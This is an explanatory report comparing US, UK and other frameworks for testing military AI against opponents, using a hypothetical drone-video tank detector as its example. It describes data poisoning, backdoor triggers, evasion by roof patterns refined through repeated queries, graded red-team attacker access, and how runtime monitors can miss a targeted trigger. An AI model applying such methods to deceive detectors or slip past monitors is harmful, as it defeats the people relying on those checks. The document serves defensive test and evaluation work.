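The main weakness of field trials is that they are expensive and sample few conditions. Suppose a unit finds all 40 hidden vehicles in an exercise. By the 3/*n* rule that civil engineers use, testers could be 95% confident that the unit misses fewer than about 7% of vehicles hidden in the same ways and in the same weather, but the result would not cover other conditions. A trial's realism also depends on what testers believe about the enemy. If intelligence reports mention nets and decoys but no painted roofs, a trial that faithfully copied the known threat would omit painted roofs.

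### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers use developmental testing to help build the system, and managers use it to learn about the system's limits and risks. Operational testing takes place closer to the decision to field the system, and a separate test agency runs it with ordinary users. US law also requires live-fire testing for many major systems. Congress introduced this requirement in the 1980s to learn what happens to a vehicle and its crew when a weapon hits them.

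| | Developmental | Operational | Live-fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the design work, and where does it fail? | Can typical users do the mission with it? | What happens when the enemy attacks it, and does a weapon have the intended effect? |
| Usual setting | Laboratory, simulation and test range | Realistic field conditions | Realistic attacks on parts or the whole system |
| For the detector | Measure the miss rate at different heights and in haze. | Have a company patrol with it against soldiers who hide their vehicles. | Poison a copy of the training data and try to deceive the camera. |

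Before operational testing begins, officials review the developmental test results, the remaining risks and the system's certifications. The Department of Defense wants developmental and operational testing to form one continuous process, because a neural network may need several rounds of training before it works well enough to field. If testers join only at the end, they may find that the training images never matched the mission, and the developers would then have to collect new images and start again.

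GAO, the audit office of Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing. They include rules that would require testers to get involved earlier, by helping to shape acquisition strategies, and users to give continuing feedback. The Defense Department fully agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main binding rules on operational and live-fire testing of AI. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies throughout the department. It supplements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing in general. The instruction covers systems on every acquisition pathway, according to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

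Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, so it covers the drone-video detector. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. If the army added a language model to summarise the detector's findings, that model would still be subject to the general instruction but not to the AI-specific manual.

The Department of Defense separates four sets of data.

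| Data set | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the network | Yes |
| Validation | Tune its settings during training | Yes |
| Test | Measure the finished network in a way that developers and testers can compare | Yes |
| Independent test | Measure operational performance | No |

The independent set must share no examples with the others. It must represent real operations, include conditions both familiar and new to the network, and allow for erroneous inputs. This addresses EASA's concern about developers who adjust a model until it passes a test they have already seen. But the manual bases the set on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning, and an enemy may change its camouflage before planners update them.

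Testers must then assess the network with the rest of the system and its users. They check whether compressing or converting the model for another computer has changed its behaviour. They also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, notice unexpected behaviour and react in time, including after the system leaves its expected performance range. For example, testers might fly into falling snow without warning the analyst and see how long the analyst keeps trusting the detector's boxes.

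Paragraph 3.4 contains the strongest requirement on hostile action. Live-fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", and must consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensors. The US manual requires testing against such threats, whereas JSP 936 requires teams to analyse them. The Department of Defense also defines evasion broadly, as any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system. This definition clearly covers a painted roof, but EASA's description of evasion as "small perturbations" might not.

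Other parts of the text are weaker. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than the theft of a model or its secrets. The list of attacks appears under live-fire testing and not under operational testing, so a small programme with no live-fire test might argue that the list doesn't apply to it. Every test plan must still account for conditions, such as malicious data poisoning, that could push the system outside its expected limits. In tests of the model on its own, testers "may include" evaluation under attack.

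The manual sets no attack budget and no pass level under attack. Testers base the amount of testing partly on a mission-based risk assessment, so the threats they test against depend on what the assessors consider likely and serious. The Director can also approve exceptions for systems on the office's oversight list.

The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs more testing. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and identify measurements that testers will repeat as the system and the threat change. Test organisations must help detect data drift promptly and support safeguards such as automatic alerts or reverting to an earlier version of the model.

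Testers cannot do any of this without seeing the training data, so the manual requires managers to secure access to the data and the model's technical specifications. The contract has to be worded carefully to provide that access. The Department of Defense warns in its February 2025 guidebook that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover training data, and that wording on "software" may not cover the trained model.

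### Methods in the two guidebooks

The guidebooks give developmental testers non-binding advice. The February edition covers AI within larger systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as the detector, but would cover a version of the drone that chose its own route.

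For such a drone, the Department of Defense recommends dividing the mission and the system into smaller parts, testing them repeatedly and combining the evidence. Testers might separately check whether the drone follows a route, searches a field, keeps its radio link and returns with enough battery. Parts that pass separately can still fail in combination. For example, a drone that descends for a better view may lose its radio link behind a hill. Engineers can find such problems sooner if they add one component at a time and test after each addition.

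Adversarial testing targets failures that a standard test plan may miss. Testers usually choose a spread of conditions and estimate performance between them, which works when performance changes smoothly. If the detector misses about 10% of tanks in test flights at 200, 500 and 800 metres, they would expect a similar miss rate at 350 metres. But a small change in input can sharply change a network's output, and at 350 metres the video compression might blur tanks just enough to raise the miss rate to 60%.

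The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst case, a red team or a search program uses each result to choose the next test, moving towards conditions in which the system does badly. The same approach can find ways an opponent could trick the system. For example, a program can alter a roof pattern thousands of times and keep the changes that lower the detector's confidence. The guidebook adds that automated tools for this work rely on an accredited simulation, one the department has approved for the purpose.

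The September guidebook recommends using simulation extensively and combining it with "live, virtual, and constructive" testing, a mixture of real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. But in February the Department of Defense reported that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) considered simulation not ready for testing AI under mission conditions. Even a simulation approved for conventional equipment would probably need new approval for AI. A pattern that defeats the detector in simulation may fail once real paint, sunlight and a moving camera affect the picture, and the simulation may miss a pattern that works outdoors. Testers can use the search to find promising attacks, but they need to try some of them outdoors before drawing conclusions about the fielded system.

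Runtime assurance works much like the monitor and backup that EASA allows around a network. The monitor checks, for instance, whether the current picture lies outside the range of the training data or whether a tiny change would alter the answer. If so, it switches to the backup. The Department of Defense asks testers to verify six things:

- the monitor recognises when the network is unreliable;
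- it switches in time, in both directions;
- the backup does the mission adequately;
- the parts do not interact harmfully;
- if a person operates the backup, the plan avoids human problems such as fatigue, inattention or slow reactions;
- the whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available.

The third check is easy to neglect. If the detector returns the whole image to the analyst, testers need to know how many vehicles a busy analyst finds without any boxes. Testers also have more to examine, because the combined system can fail in ways that neither the detector nor the analyst could alone.

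Both guidebooks recommend assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. According to the Department of Defense, this documentation and developmental test results form the basis for the safety approval a system needs before service personnel take part in operational testing. CDAO also suggests using an assurance case to decide which possible failures to test, because results at a few test points cannot predict results at the rest. The September guidebook adds System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method developed by Leveson, the critic of safety cases. It identifies unsafe control decisions as well as broken parts.

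The September guidebook also includes task-based certification, which approves a system for particular tasks. An army might certify the self-flying drone to follow a road in daylight but not to search a village at night. This gives commanders clearer guidance than a single certificate for the whole aircraft. To be useful in combat, each certificate would also have to list the hostile actions included in the tests, because "follow a road in daylight" could describe a trial with or without jamming.

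### What the digital office asks about attacks, poisoning and drift

CDAO leads the department's guidance on AI assurance. Its test-strategy framework covers the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it and its performance in realistic missions. The office also manages the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of questions and documents for project teams. The toolkit's testing questions appear in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*.

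| Subject | Test-strategy framework | Responsible AI Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Use a threat model to identify threats and the failures they could cause. Write test cases, create adversarial examples and search automatically for new weaknesses. | Have the system and its components been tested against adversarial attack and malicious use? Use red teams or bounties "if applicable". |
| Poisoning | Address tampering with training data as a vulnerability specific to AI. | Have they been tested against data poisoning? |
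| Drift | Measure performance continuously, especially after deployment, and set thresholds for intervention. | Have they been tested against drift in the data, the model or the relationship it learned? |

The framework gives testers more guidance than the toolkit, because a team that knows its likely attackers can derive tests from that knowledge. A team could truthfully answer "yes" to each of the toolkit's questions after one weak test. However, the toolkit has separate questions about whether the team has done threat modelling and a security review, and a careful reviewer could demand to see the results. The Department of Defense considers threat models potentially very valuable but warns that building and updating them usually takes considerable expertise and money.

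The framework lists changed surroundings, software updates and physical problems such as a dirty lens as causes of drift. It also recommends fielding a system in phases, for example to a few selected users first. A small release limits the damage from an unexpected failure, but it may give the enemy little reason to respond. The detector could work well for one company all summer and encounter painted roofs for the first time only after the whole army has adopted it.

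### What binds, and what survived 2025 and 2026

The testing rules stayed in place while acquisition policy changed widely. In January 2026 the department replaced its long-standing process for setting military requirements, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, its training body for acquisition staff. The log lists no replacement for Instruction 5000.98. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included Manual 5000.101 with no amendments. That month the department's instruction on cyber capabilities, *DoWI 3600.03* (2026), also required testing under Instruction 5000.98.

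| Document | Force | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.98 | Binding | Still in use in July |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | On the official list in July, unamended |
| February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice | No replacement in the acquisition log |
| September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice | No known replacement |
| CDAO test-strategy framework | Advice | Unclear |
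| Responsible AI Toolkit | Advice, though Manual 5000.101 refers testers to it | Online in September 2025; later status unclear |

People still have to enforce the binding rules, and the defense secretary sharply cut the Director's staff in May 2025. Directive 3000.09 also requires a senior review of autonomous weapons.

The February guidebook left AI-specific cyber risks to a later publication on cyber testing. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) has since set binding procedures for developmental cyber testing. As with the civil aviation standards, someone still has to take responsibility for attacks that involve no electronic intrusion, such as paint on a roof.

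Congress added AI security requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to establish a policy that addresses threats including model tampering, model extraction, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a language model's input. Section 1513 calls for a security framework that the department would apply to its AI suppliers. These requirements cover generative AI, which Manual 5000.101 excludes, but they concern the protection of models and their supply chains and do not set a level of performance that a unit must achieve while an enemy attacks its AI.

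## The adversarial-environment position: test against an opponent and limit approval to what was tested

The US rules require testers to attack military AI, but they leave open how capable the attacker should be and what the system may be used for after a good result. Some researchers and officials would start with those questions. In their view, an opponent is a normal operating condition in war, so tests without one are weak evidence of how a system will perform in use. Taken to its conclusion, this view means approving a system to operate only under the hostile actions that testers have tried, and reassessing it whenever the threat or the system changes.

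No single standard contains the whole procedure. Its parts come mainly from a study for the US Air Force, two safety researchers and the Pentagon's research agency. The rule that approval should cover only what was tested extends their arguments, and no published framework appears to state it in full.

### Why an opponent counts as a normal condition

An enemy has little reason to hide from a detector that finds few tanks. Once the detector works well, every tank it finds gives the enemy a reason to study the detector. A trial without an opponent therefore measures performance under conditions that will soon change if the detector is good. Such trials are still worth running because they can identify a detector that misses even a parked tank in sunshine, but a pass shows only that the detector is ready for harder tests.

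Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons already partly reflects this position. Directive 3000.09 has the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judge them in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of the Air Force study, cites the directive. Its expert committee thought ordinary break-ins to software and networks would often matter more than attacks peculiar to AI, but warned that an enemy can also use camouflage and deception, without touching the network, to mislead a model or contaminate the data it later learns from.

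The study found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI anywhere near as rigorously as its other weapons, Federal News Network reported. Fifteen months after the study, Manual 5000.101 brought the rules closer to the committee's position by making attacks on the data, the model and the sensors part of live-fire testing.

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they draw on safety engineering to argue that evidence can support a safety claim only if the claim specifies a use, a setting and an acceptable level of risk. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, nobody can check a claim that the detector is simply "robust". *Mind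 the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of general-purpose models, calls a checkable claim a "scoped and falsifiable claim". One example is the security claim in the detector's safety case, which caps the miss rate under attack at one in five.

Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions, rather than the companies that build the models, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their example is Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. This conflicts with MOD's willingness to compare a new system with the people it replaces, a comparison that is already weak when the system faces an opponent.

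AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* treats the present lack of evidence as strong support for a moratorium on military AI. Limiting approval to tested threats would be more permissive, since it would allow use where the test evidence supported it. Neither proposal has become US policy.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, says on *SABER*, the web page for its red-teaming programme, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. That is a good reason for field tests, but it also means that nobody can yet point to a record of such attacks succeeding in operations.

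### Writing the threat model

The procedure begins with a written threat model. Bastian (2025), a US Army officer who then managed the SABER programme, marks eight points at which an enemy could attack a battlefield system in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The earliest is the landscape, which an enemy can arrange so that misleading pictures enter the training data. The enemy can also attack the sensor, the link that carries its data, the database, the model or the live feed. The last two points are querying the model to learn about it and showing it a trigger or patch during an operation.

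Public catalogues help a team avoid omissions. NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines and classifies attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATLAS, a free database of attacker behaviour and case studies. EN 304 223, a standard from the European body ETSI, sets security requirements for the people who build and run AI systems. It began as a technical specification in 2025.

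| Catalogue | How it is organised | Use for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | By the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning under attack | Describe each threat in terms that another team will understand. |
| MITRE ATLAS | By tactics, such as reconnaissance or gaining access to a model, and the techniques that serve each one | Plan a red team's moves, from researching the supplier to hiding a column of tanks. |
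| ETSI EN 304 223 | By 13 principles that run from design to disposal | Check how the supplier protects its data and tests each release. |

These catalogues mainly cover civilian technology, so an army needs intelligence to learn what a particular enemy owns or intends. Bartlett (2024), in *Assuring AI in Security- and Safety-Critical Environments*, complained that there was no detailed framework for modelling threats to AI consistently. He overstated the gap, since ATLAS was already public, and his employer, the defence supplier Leonardo, has a commercial interest in security work. But two teams could still choose very different threats from the same catalogue.

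### Grading attackers by knowledge and access

A team then ranks its possible attackers, because it can learn little about what an ordinary tank crew could do from a roof pattern that someone designed with a stolen copy of the network. The table uses invented figures to show how the detector's results might look.

| Attacker | Knowledge and access | What the red team tries | Vehicles the network misses |
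|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Ordinary traffic | 10% |
| Tank crew | Knows that drones are watching | Nets, decoys and parking under trees | 15% |
| Enemy laboratory | Knows the type of network and trains a substitute | Roof patterns that fool the substitute | 30% |
| Laboratory with a captured command-post computer | Can submit pictures and see the boxes | Patterns refined over 1,000 tries | 55% |
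| Laboratory with an inside source | Has the network and its training pictures | The best pattern that specialists can design in a month | 85% |

How far down the table to test is disputed. The National Academies concluded that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with normal protections, and urged testers to separate practical threats from academic ones. On that view, the last row deserves less money than the second and third. But the same committee accepted that an attack developed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one. Armies also lose equipment in war, which could expose a secret network to the enemy.

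DARPA's programme should produce evidence on this point. According to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about each system so that researchers can see how much access matters.

### An independent red team against the whole system

The red team needs to be independent of the developers and free to change its methods until an attack succeeds. It also has to attack more than the network. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects how models, users and surroundings interact. They propose red teaming both the model and the entire system throughout its development. For the detector, red teaming the system might show that thirty cheap decoys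 exhaust the analyst, a weakness that no test of the network would reveal. The National Academies found that researchers did not yet have a good understanding of how attacks affect people and AI working together.

Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, propose building on cyber red teaming, an older practice with formal rules of engagement and methods for imitating realistic adversaries. They note that AI often contains flaws that nobody can patch, which changes how a team should disclose and reduce them. If retraining cannot fix the detector's weakness to a certain roof pattern, the red team's report could help an attacker for as long as the detector is in service.

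Khlaaf and Myers West are sceptical of what AI companies call red teaming. The term usually means probing a model for harmful answers without a defined setting in which to judge the harm, and they say this cannot show that a system meets a safety or security requirement. Their criticism doesn't rule out the kind of red team described above, but it means the team needs a stated claim to attack. An official learns much more from "we tried for a month and could not raise the miss rate above one in five" than from "we tried for a month and found eleven problems".

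DARPA's SABER programme comes closest to putting this into practice. Bastian plans attacks that combine physical, AI, cyber and electronic methods, which he says no earlier work had done. The targets are an uncrewed ground vehicle that drives itself cross-country and a drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine, so the red team can learn from each one before the next.

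The programme covers cyber and electronic attacks that make the AI err, but not those with purely conventional effects. For example, it would not cover jamming that only cuts the detector's radio link, so an army would need to test for that separately.

### Measuring how performance falls

A single result under attack is hard to interpret, so testers measure how performance declines as attacks become stronger. In the table above, the detector performs adequately against nets and decoys but degrades badly once the enemy can query it. An official can then ask how likely the enemy is to gain that access.

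Bastian also scores how much effort an attack takes. Let *B* be the system's performance without an attack and *N* its performance under attack, so that *P* = *N*/*B* is the share of performance that survives. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. The red team's effectiveness is:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *θ*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *θ*<sub>C</sub>*C*)

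Suppose a captured computer helps an enemy cut the share of vehicles the detector boxes from 90% to 45%, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* is 0.3, *C* is 0.1 and the weights are equal, *R* is about 3.3. If the same attack takes twice as long, *R* falls to 2.5, although the detector misses as many vehicles. A commander needs to see the three components separately, because an enemy with a year to prepare may not care about time. Bastian calls 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, which is confusing because 1/*R* falls as attacks become quicker, cheaper and more damaging.

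The programme aims to increase *R* by 10%, 20% and 40% over the first experiment. These targets measure whether the red team is improving, but they do not set a pass threshold for vehicles.

SABER follows an earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019 and produced open-source tools for attacking models and comparing defences. SABER was just starting work in 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract that February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published exercise results by late 2026. If the programme runs for 24 months from February 2026, it will end in early 2028.

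Bastian reported in 2025 that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that the department had nowhere for them to practise combined attacks. An army that wanted to adopt the whole procedure would therefore struggle to find qualified people to carry it out.

### A fallback for attacks that succeed

Some attacks will get through, so the team has to define what the system does next. One option is a monitor and backup like those EASA and the Pentagon already describe. Since testers cannot try every possible backdoor trigger, the National Academies suggest planting a backdoor and checking that the monitor detects the resulting failure.

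Monitoring works best when an attack degrades performance generally. A trigger that hides one tank barely changes the detector's average output, so the monitor would not flag it. The detector therefore needs a fallback that applies even without an alarm, such as the existing order that patrols never assume a road is clear because the detector shows nothing. The committee also mentions "battle reserve" models, which an army could presumably keep unused until war so that the enemy could not study them beforehand.

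### Approval that covers only the tested threats

The threat set extends the idea of an ODD to hostile action. Nobody approves the detector for night flights if it has been tested only in daylight. Likewise, if the red team has tried only nets and decoys, approvers should not assume the detector can withstand a purpose-made roof pattern.

The comparison has a weakness. A commander can keep the drone on the ground at night but cannot forbid the enemy to paint its roofs. The limit has to apply to something the army controls, such as where it uses the detector, against whom and how heavily it relies on the boxes. An authorisation might read:

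> *The brigade may use the detector for daylight reconnaissance over farmland against forces that have nets, decoys and patterns designed without access to our network. Approval lapses if we retrain the network, if a command-post computer goes missing, or if intelligence reports a new form of camouflage.*

Whoever signs this can see what the evidence covers. A unit facing a more capable enemy would have to get more tests done or treat the boxes as a minor aid.

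There are good reasons for approval to lapse. In its February guidebook, the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system's configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Bartlett recommends repeating test attacks regularly, because adversaries can suddenly become more capable. The National Academies caution that retraining also gives the enemy another chance to corrupt the data.

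*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, an undated document that names no author or publisher, gives similar advice. It calls for retesting a system before it moves to a different operating environment and reassessing hazards when the environment changes significantly. It also recommends red teams that attack the logic of a design, but it does not limit approval to the threats the teams tested. The document may be a white paper that CNAS, in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), attributes to American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, who completed it after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The subject and title match closely, but the link is unconfirmed, so the document carries little authority of its own.

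The conditions for renewal work only if somebody notices when they occur. The detector's log does not record tanks that everyone missed, so the army would need outside evidence, such as patrol reports, a second type of sensor or inspections of captured vehicles. A sudden gap between the tanks patrols encounter and those the detector marked would be grounds for suspending approval, even before anyone understood the cause.

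### Cost, secrecy, delay and unknown attacks

This procedure is expensive. Testing each row of the attacker table requires specialists, range time and vehicles, and every renewal repeats some of that work. Bartlett acknowledges that money can be a barrier. The two SABER contracts total almost $8 million, though besides tests they cover research and new tools, which later teams might reuse. An army could also reserve the full procedure for systems whose failure could kill people and use a lighter version for logistics-planning software.

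Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a red team's report is as sensitive as the certification files that allies hesitate to share. The National Academies want suitable classification for this work, partly because the same attacks may succeed against the enemy's own AI. If developers train a model too heavily on examples of attacks, an enemy may also be able to work out which attacks they prepared for. But Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military classification, combined with corporate secrecy, shields systems from independent scrutiny. One compromise is to give cleared assessors the full report and tell units only the limits on use. The analyst needs to know that the boxes are unreliable against a certain brigade, but doesn't need to know the pattern itself.

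The objection about delay is strong because the enemy can exploit the rule. If approval lapses whenever new camouflage appears, the enemy could force the army to stop using the detector by painting a few lorries, even if the paint didn't fool it. The army would lose a useful warning of ambushes while it waited for tests. A workable rule would restrict use instead of ending it, perhaps by requiring analysts to search every frame until a red team had tested the new pattern. The army would still have to stop using some systems, such as a weapon that picks its own targets, because no analyst could catch a mistake before it caused harm.

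The most serious objection is that armies will prepare only for attacks they already know. The National Academies found that defences designed for known attacks do not work against novel ones, and that greater robustness often seems to reduce performance in ordinary use. An adaptive red team helps because it invents attacks instead of working through a list, but it has limited time and imagination. Officials may also mistake a long list of tested threats for general protection.

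Researchers have tried to avoid relying on the list by developing "certifiable robustness", a mathematical guarantee that covers every change within a set limit. For an image classifier, the guarantee could cover any patch up to a certain size, whatever its pattern. The committee considered this promising, though the methods had tended to reduce accuracy, require a lot of computing power and apply only in restricted cases. An enemy could still use a larger patch or a tactic the guarantee doesn't cover, such as hiding the tank in a barn.

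## Where the frameworks part on hostile action

Full testing against an opponent has seven elements: a team names hostile action, writes a threat model, tests the system against attacks, uses independent attackers, sets a pass level, retests when the threat changes, and approves the system only for the threats it tested. None of the main frameworks appears to require all seven. Most require teams to consider an opponent, but they differ on whether anyone has to attack the system, and none appears to set a score the system must reach under attack.

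### The comparison

In the table, "requires" means that the text uses compulsory wording, even if the document is voluntary. "Recommends" means that the text advises the step, and "silent" means that it does not call for the step. Where a text has only a related provision, the cell names it. A question mark means that the answer is unconfirmed. Numbers refer to paragraphs or sections.

The US row includes Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), because live-fire tests of AI must follow it. The marks in that row are based on the two manuals because the guidebooks are only advisory.

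| Framework | Names hostile action | Threat model | Attack tests | Independent attackers | Pass level under attack | Retest when the threat changes | Approval limited to tested threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD, JSP 936 | Requires (197) | Requires (79) | Recommends, for civil robots (36) | Silent | Silent | Recommends (195) | Silent |
| NATO, principles and strategy | Requires (2021 strategy, on interference) | Recommends (2021 strategy) | Recommends (2021 strategy, "stress-testing") | Silent | Silent | ? | ? |
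| European Defence Agency, white paper and risk annex | Recommends (annex) | Recommends (annex) | ? | Silent (annex) | Silent (annex) | Recommends (9.2.6) | ? |
| Def Stan 00-056 | Requires (cyber clauses) | Hazards from all credible causes | Methods that can find counter-evidence | Optional safety auditor | An accountable person judges the risk | ? | ? |
| AMLAS | ? | No stage requires one | No stage requires them | Independent verifiers (stage 5) | Only if the team sets one (stage 2) | ? | Gives no approvals |
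| Aviation: EASA's 2024 guidance, with ED-324 still in draft | Requires (security objectives) | Requires (security objectives) | Recommends (robustness tests) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Cars: ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO/SAE 21434 for security | Requires (21434) | Requires (21434) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Department of Defense, Manuals 5000.101 and 5000.99, with guidebooks | Requires (5000.101, 3.4) | Requires (5000.99, 4.1.d) | Requires (5000.101, 3.4; 5000.99, 4.1.c) | Requires, for cyber attacks where applicable (5000.99, 3.3.d) | Silent | Requires (5000.101, 4.1.a) | Silent |

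### Thinking about an opponent and attacking the system

The first two columns agree, but the work required differs greatly. JSP 936 requires an analysis of "reasonable" threats and lets the team choose its form. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99 requires a mission-based risk assessment that draws on current intelligence and ends with attack scenarios and recommended tests. Assessors should consider whole families of threats when they have little intelligence on a particular enemy. A detector team could therefore include visual deception in its assessment even without any reports of painted roofs.

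*The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (Department of War, 2026) describes one way to find such scenarios before changes to the design become expensive. In an exercise much like a wargame, an operational team carries out a realistic mission, an opposing team attacks it by cyber means, and a leadership team oversees both. For the detector, one team would plan a patrol and the other would try to blind the detector. The guide covers only cyber attacks, so someone would have to add the attacks that use paint and decoys.

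The frameworks differ more clearly on attack tests, such as those for data poisoning. MOD requires teams to assure and document the origin of all training and test data, partly to keep out vulnerabilities that an adversary has planted. US live-fire testing must include poisoning attacks. An army has good reason to want both. Records might show that some pictures came from an unknown website, but not that a trusted labeller had planted a trigger. A poisoning test can't establish whether a trigger is already there, but it shows what one would do to the detector.

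US rules on operational testing also make it harder for a small programme to avoid adversarial testing by arguing that it needs no live-fire test. Manual 5000.99 requires adversarial tests within integrated and operational testing. Its parent, the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires evaluation against the threats that testers expect during the programme's life. These tests may not, however, include every AI attack on the live-fire list.

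Only the US manuals clearly require outside attackers. Where applicable, testers must represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous" courses of action, with a cyber red team among the attackers. The Department of Defense also has them start cyber attacks from whichever of three positions apply: no access, virtual access only, and both physical and virtual access. For the detector, these could be an enemy outside the network, a hacker with a stolen password, and a unit that has captured a command-post computer. This partly grades attackers by what they can reach.

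The Department of Defense also gives operational tests some independence from developers. It lets the contractor's staff take part only in roles they would have on real missions, so the detector's developers could not coach the analyst during the test. A separate department instruction covers cyber red teams that the National Security Agency certifies and US Cyber Command accredits to work on the department's networks. Those credentials are for cyber operations and do not show that a team can design a roof pattern.

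### Why the last three columns are mostly empty

A framework may leave out a step because it has a different purpose. AMLAS takes its safety requirements from the larger system, so whoever analyses that system has to account for enemy action. NATO's principles are a political agreement among governments that use different tests. Neither document is an obvious place to set a maximum miss rate.

Secrecy does not fully explain why JSP 936 sets no pass level for performance under attack. An army should not publish how many tanks its detector misses under attack, but a public directive can require every project to set a secret figure. MOD already requires performance targets for the operating context, and could extend that requirement to performance under attack without publishing the results. The lack of a pass level therefore looks like an omission.

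Department of Defense Manual 5000.99 instead requires testers to identify the thresholds in the operating environment at which a system can still support its mission. For the detector, they might report that analysts cope until about 20 decoys appear at once. A commander could use that finding more easily than a simple pass result. But the finding does not stop a weak system from entering service unless someone has decided how many decoys the analysts should be able to handle.

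The UK rules require retesting mainly when the system changes. MOD requires new tests when a team updates its AI, and monitoring to check that the system stays within its ODD. It also recommends continuous assurance of security and suggests that systems may need to defend and monitor themselves. But if the enemy repaints its lorries, the detector has not changed, and on a narrow reading neither has an ODD of daylight and open farmland, so the rules would not require a new test.

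US rules do account for enemy action. Manual 5000.101 requires repeat measurements, and the Department of Defense also provides for follow-on operational tests when new threats appear. It wants these tests to be more frequent and flexible for AI. However, follow-on testing does not apply to urgent purchases or to the "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding. A detector that the army bought in a hurry might most need retesting, since its first tests were probably short. The monitoring plan in Manual 5000.101 would still apply to it.

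No framework in the table clearly limits approval to the threats tested, but JSP 936 comes close. MOD defines the approved ODD as the environment in which the AI "has been demonstrated as achieving acceptable performance". If a team described the enemy's methods as part of that environment, approval would cover only the methods it had tested the AI against. The directive permits this reading but doesn't require it, and one added sentence in the next edition would be enough to do so.

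US officials who approve systems see the results of test attacks. Programme managers must send cyber survivability data to the officials who grant authority to operate on a network. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the 2026 manual on developmental cyber testing also ties performance in those tests to production and fielding decisions. An official who reads that the red team tried only network attacks can restrict the detector's use but does not have to.

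### One safety argument or a separate security file

The frameworks also differ on where to address hostile action. Kapusta and colleagues put safety and security in a single argument, while civil aviation and the car industry have separate security standards that are linked to the safety work.

The best reason to cover accidents and attacks in a single argument is that a patrol suffers the same ambush whether fog or enemy paint hid the tank. The risk owner must decide whether the total risk is tolerable, and can't do that from a file that covers only accidents. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud similarly argued in *Security-Informed Safety* (2013) that a system that is not secure cannot be considered safe.

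Supporters of a separate file point out that security fixes move faster than safety approvals, and that the evidence behind them often has to be limited to fewer readers. Security staff also protect things whose loss injures nobody at the time, such as a secret model.

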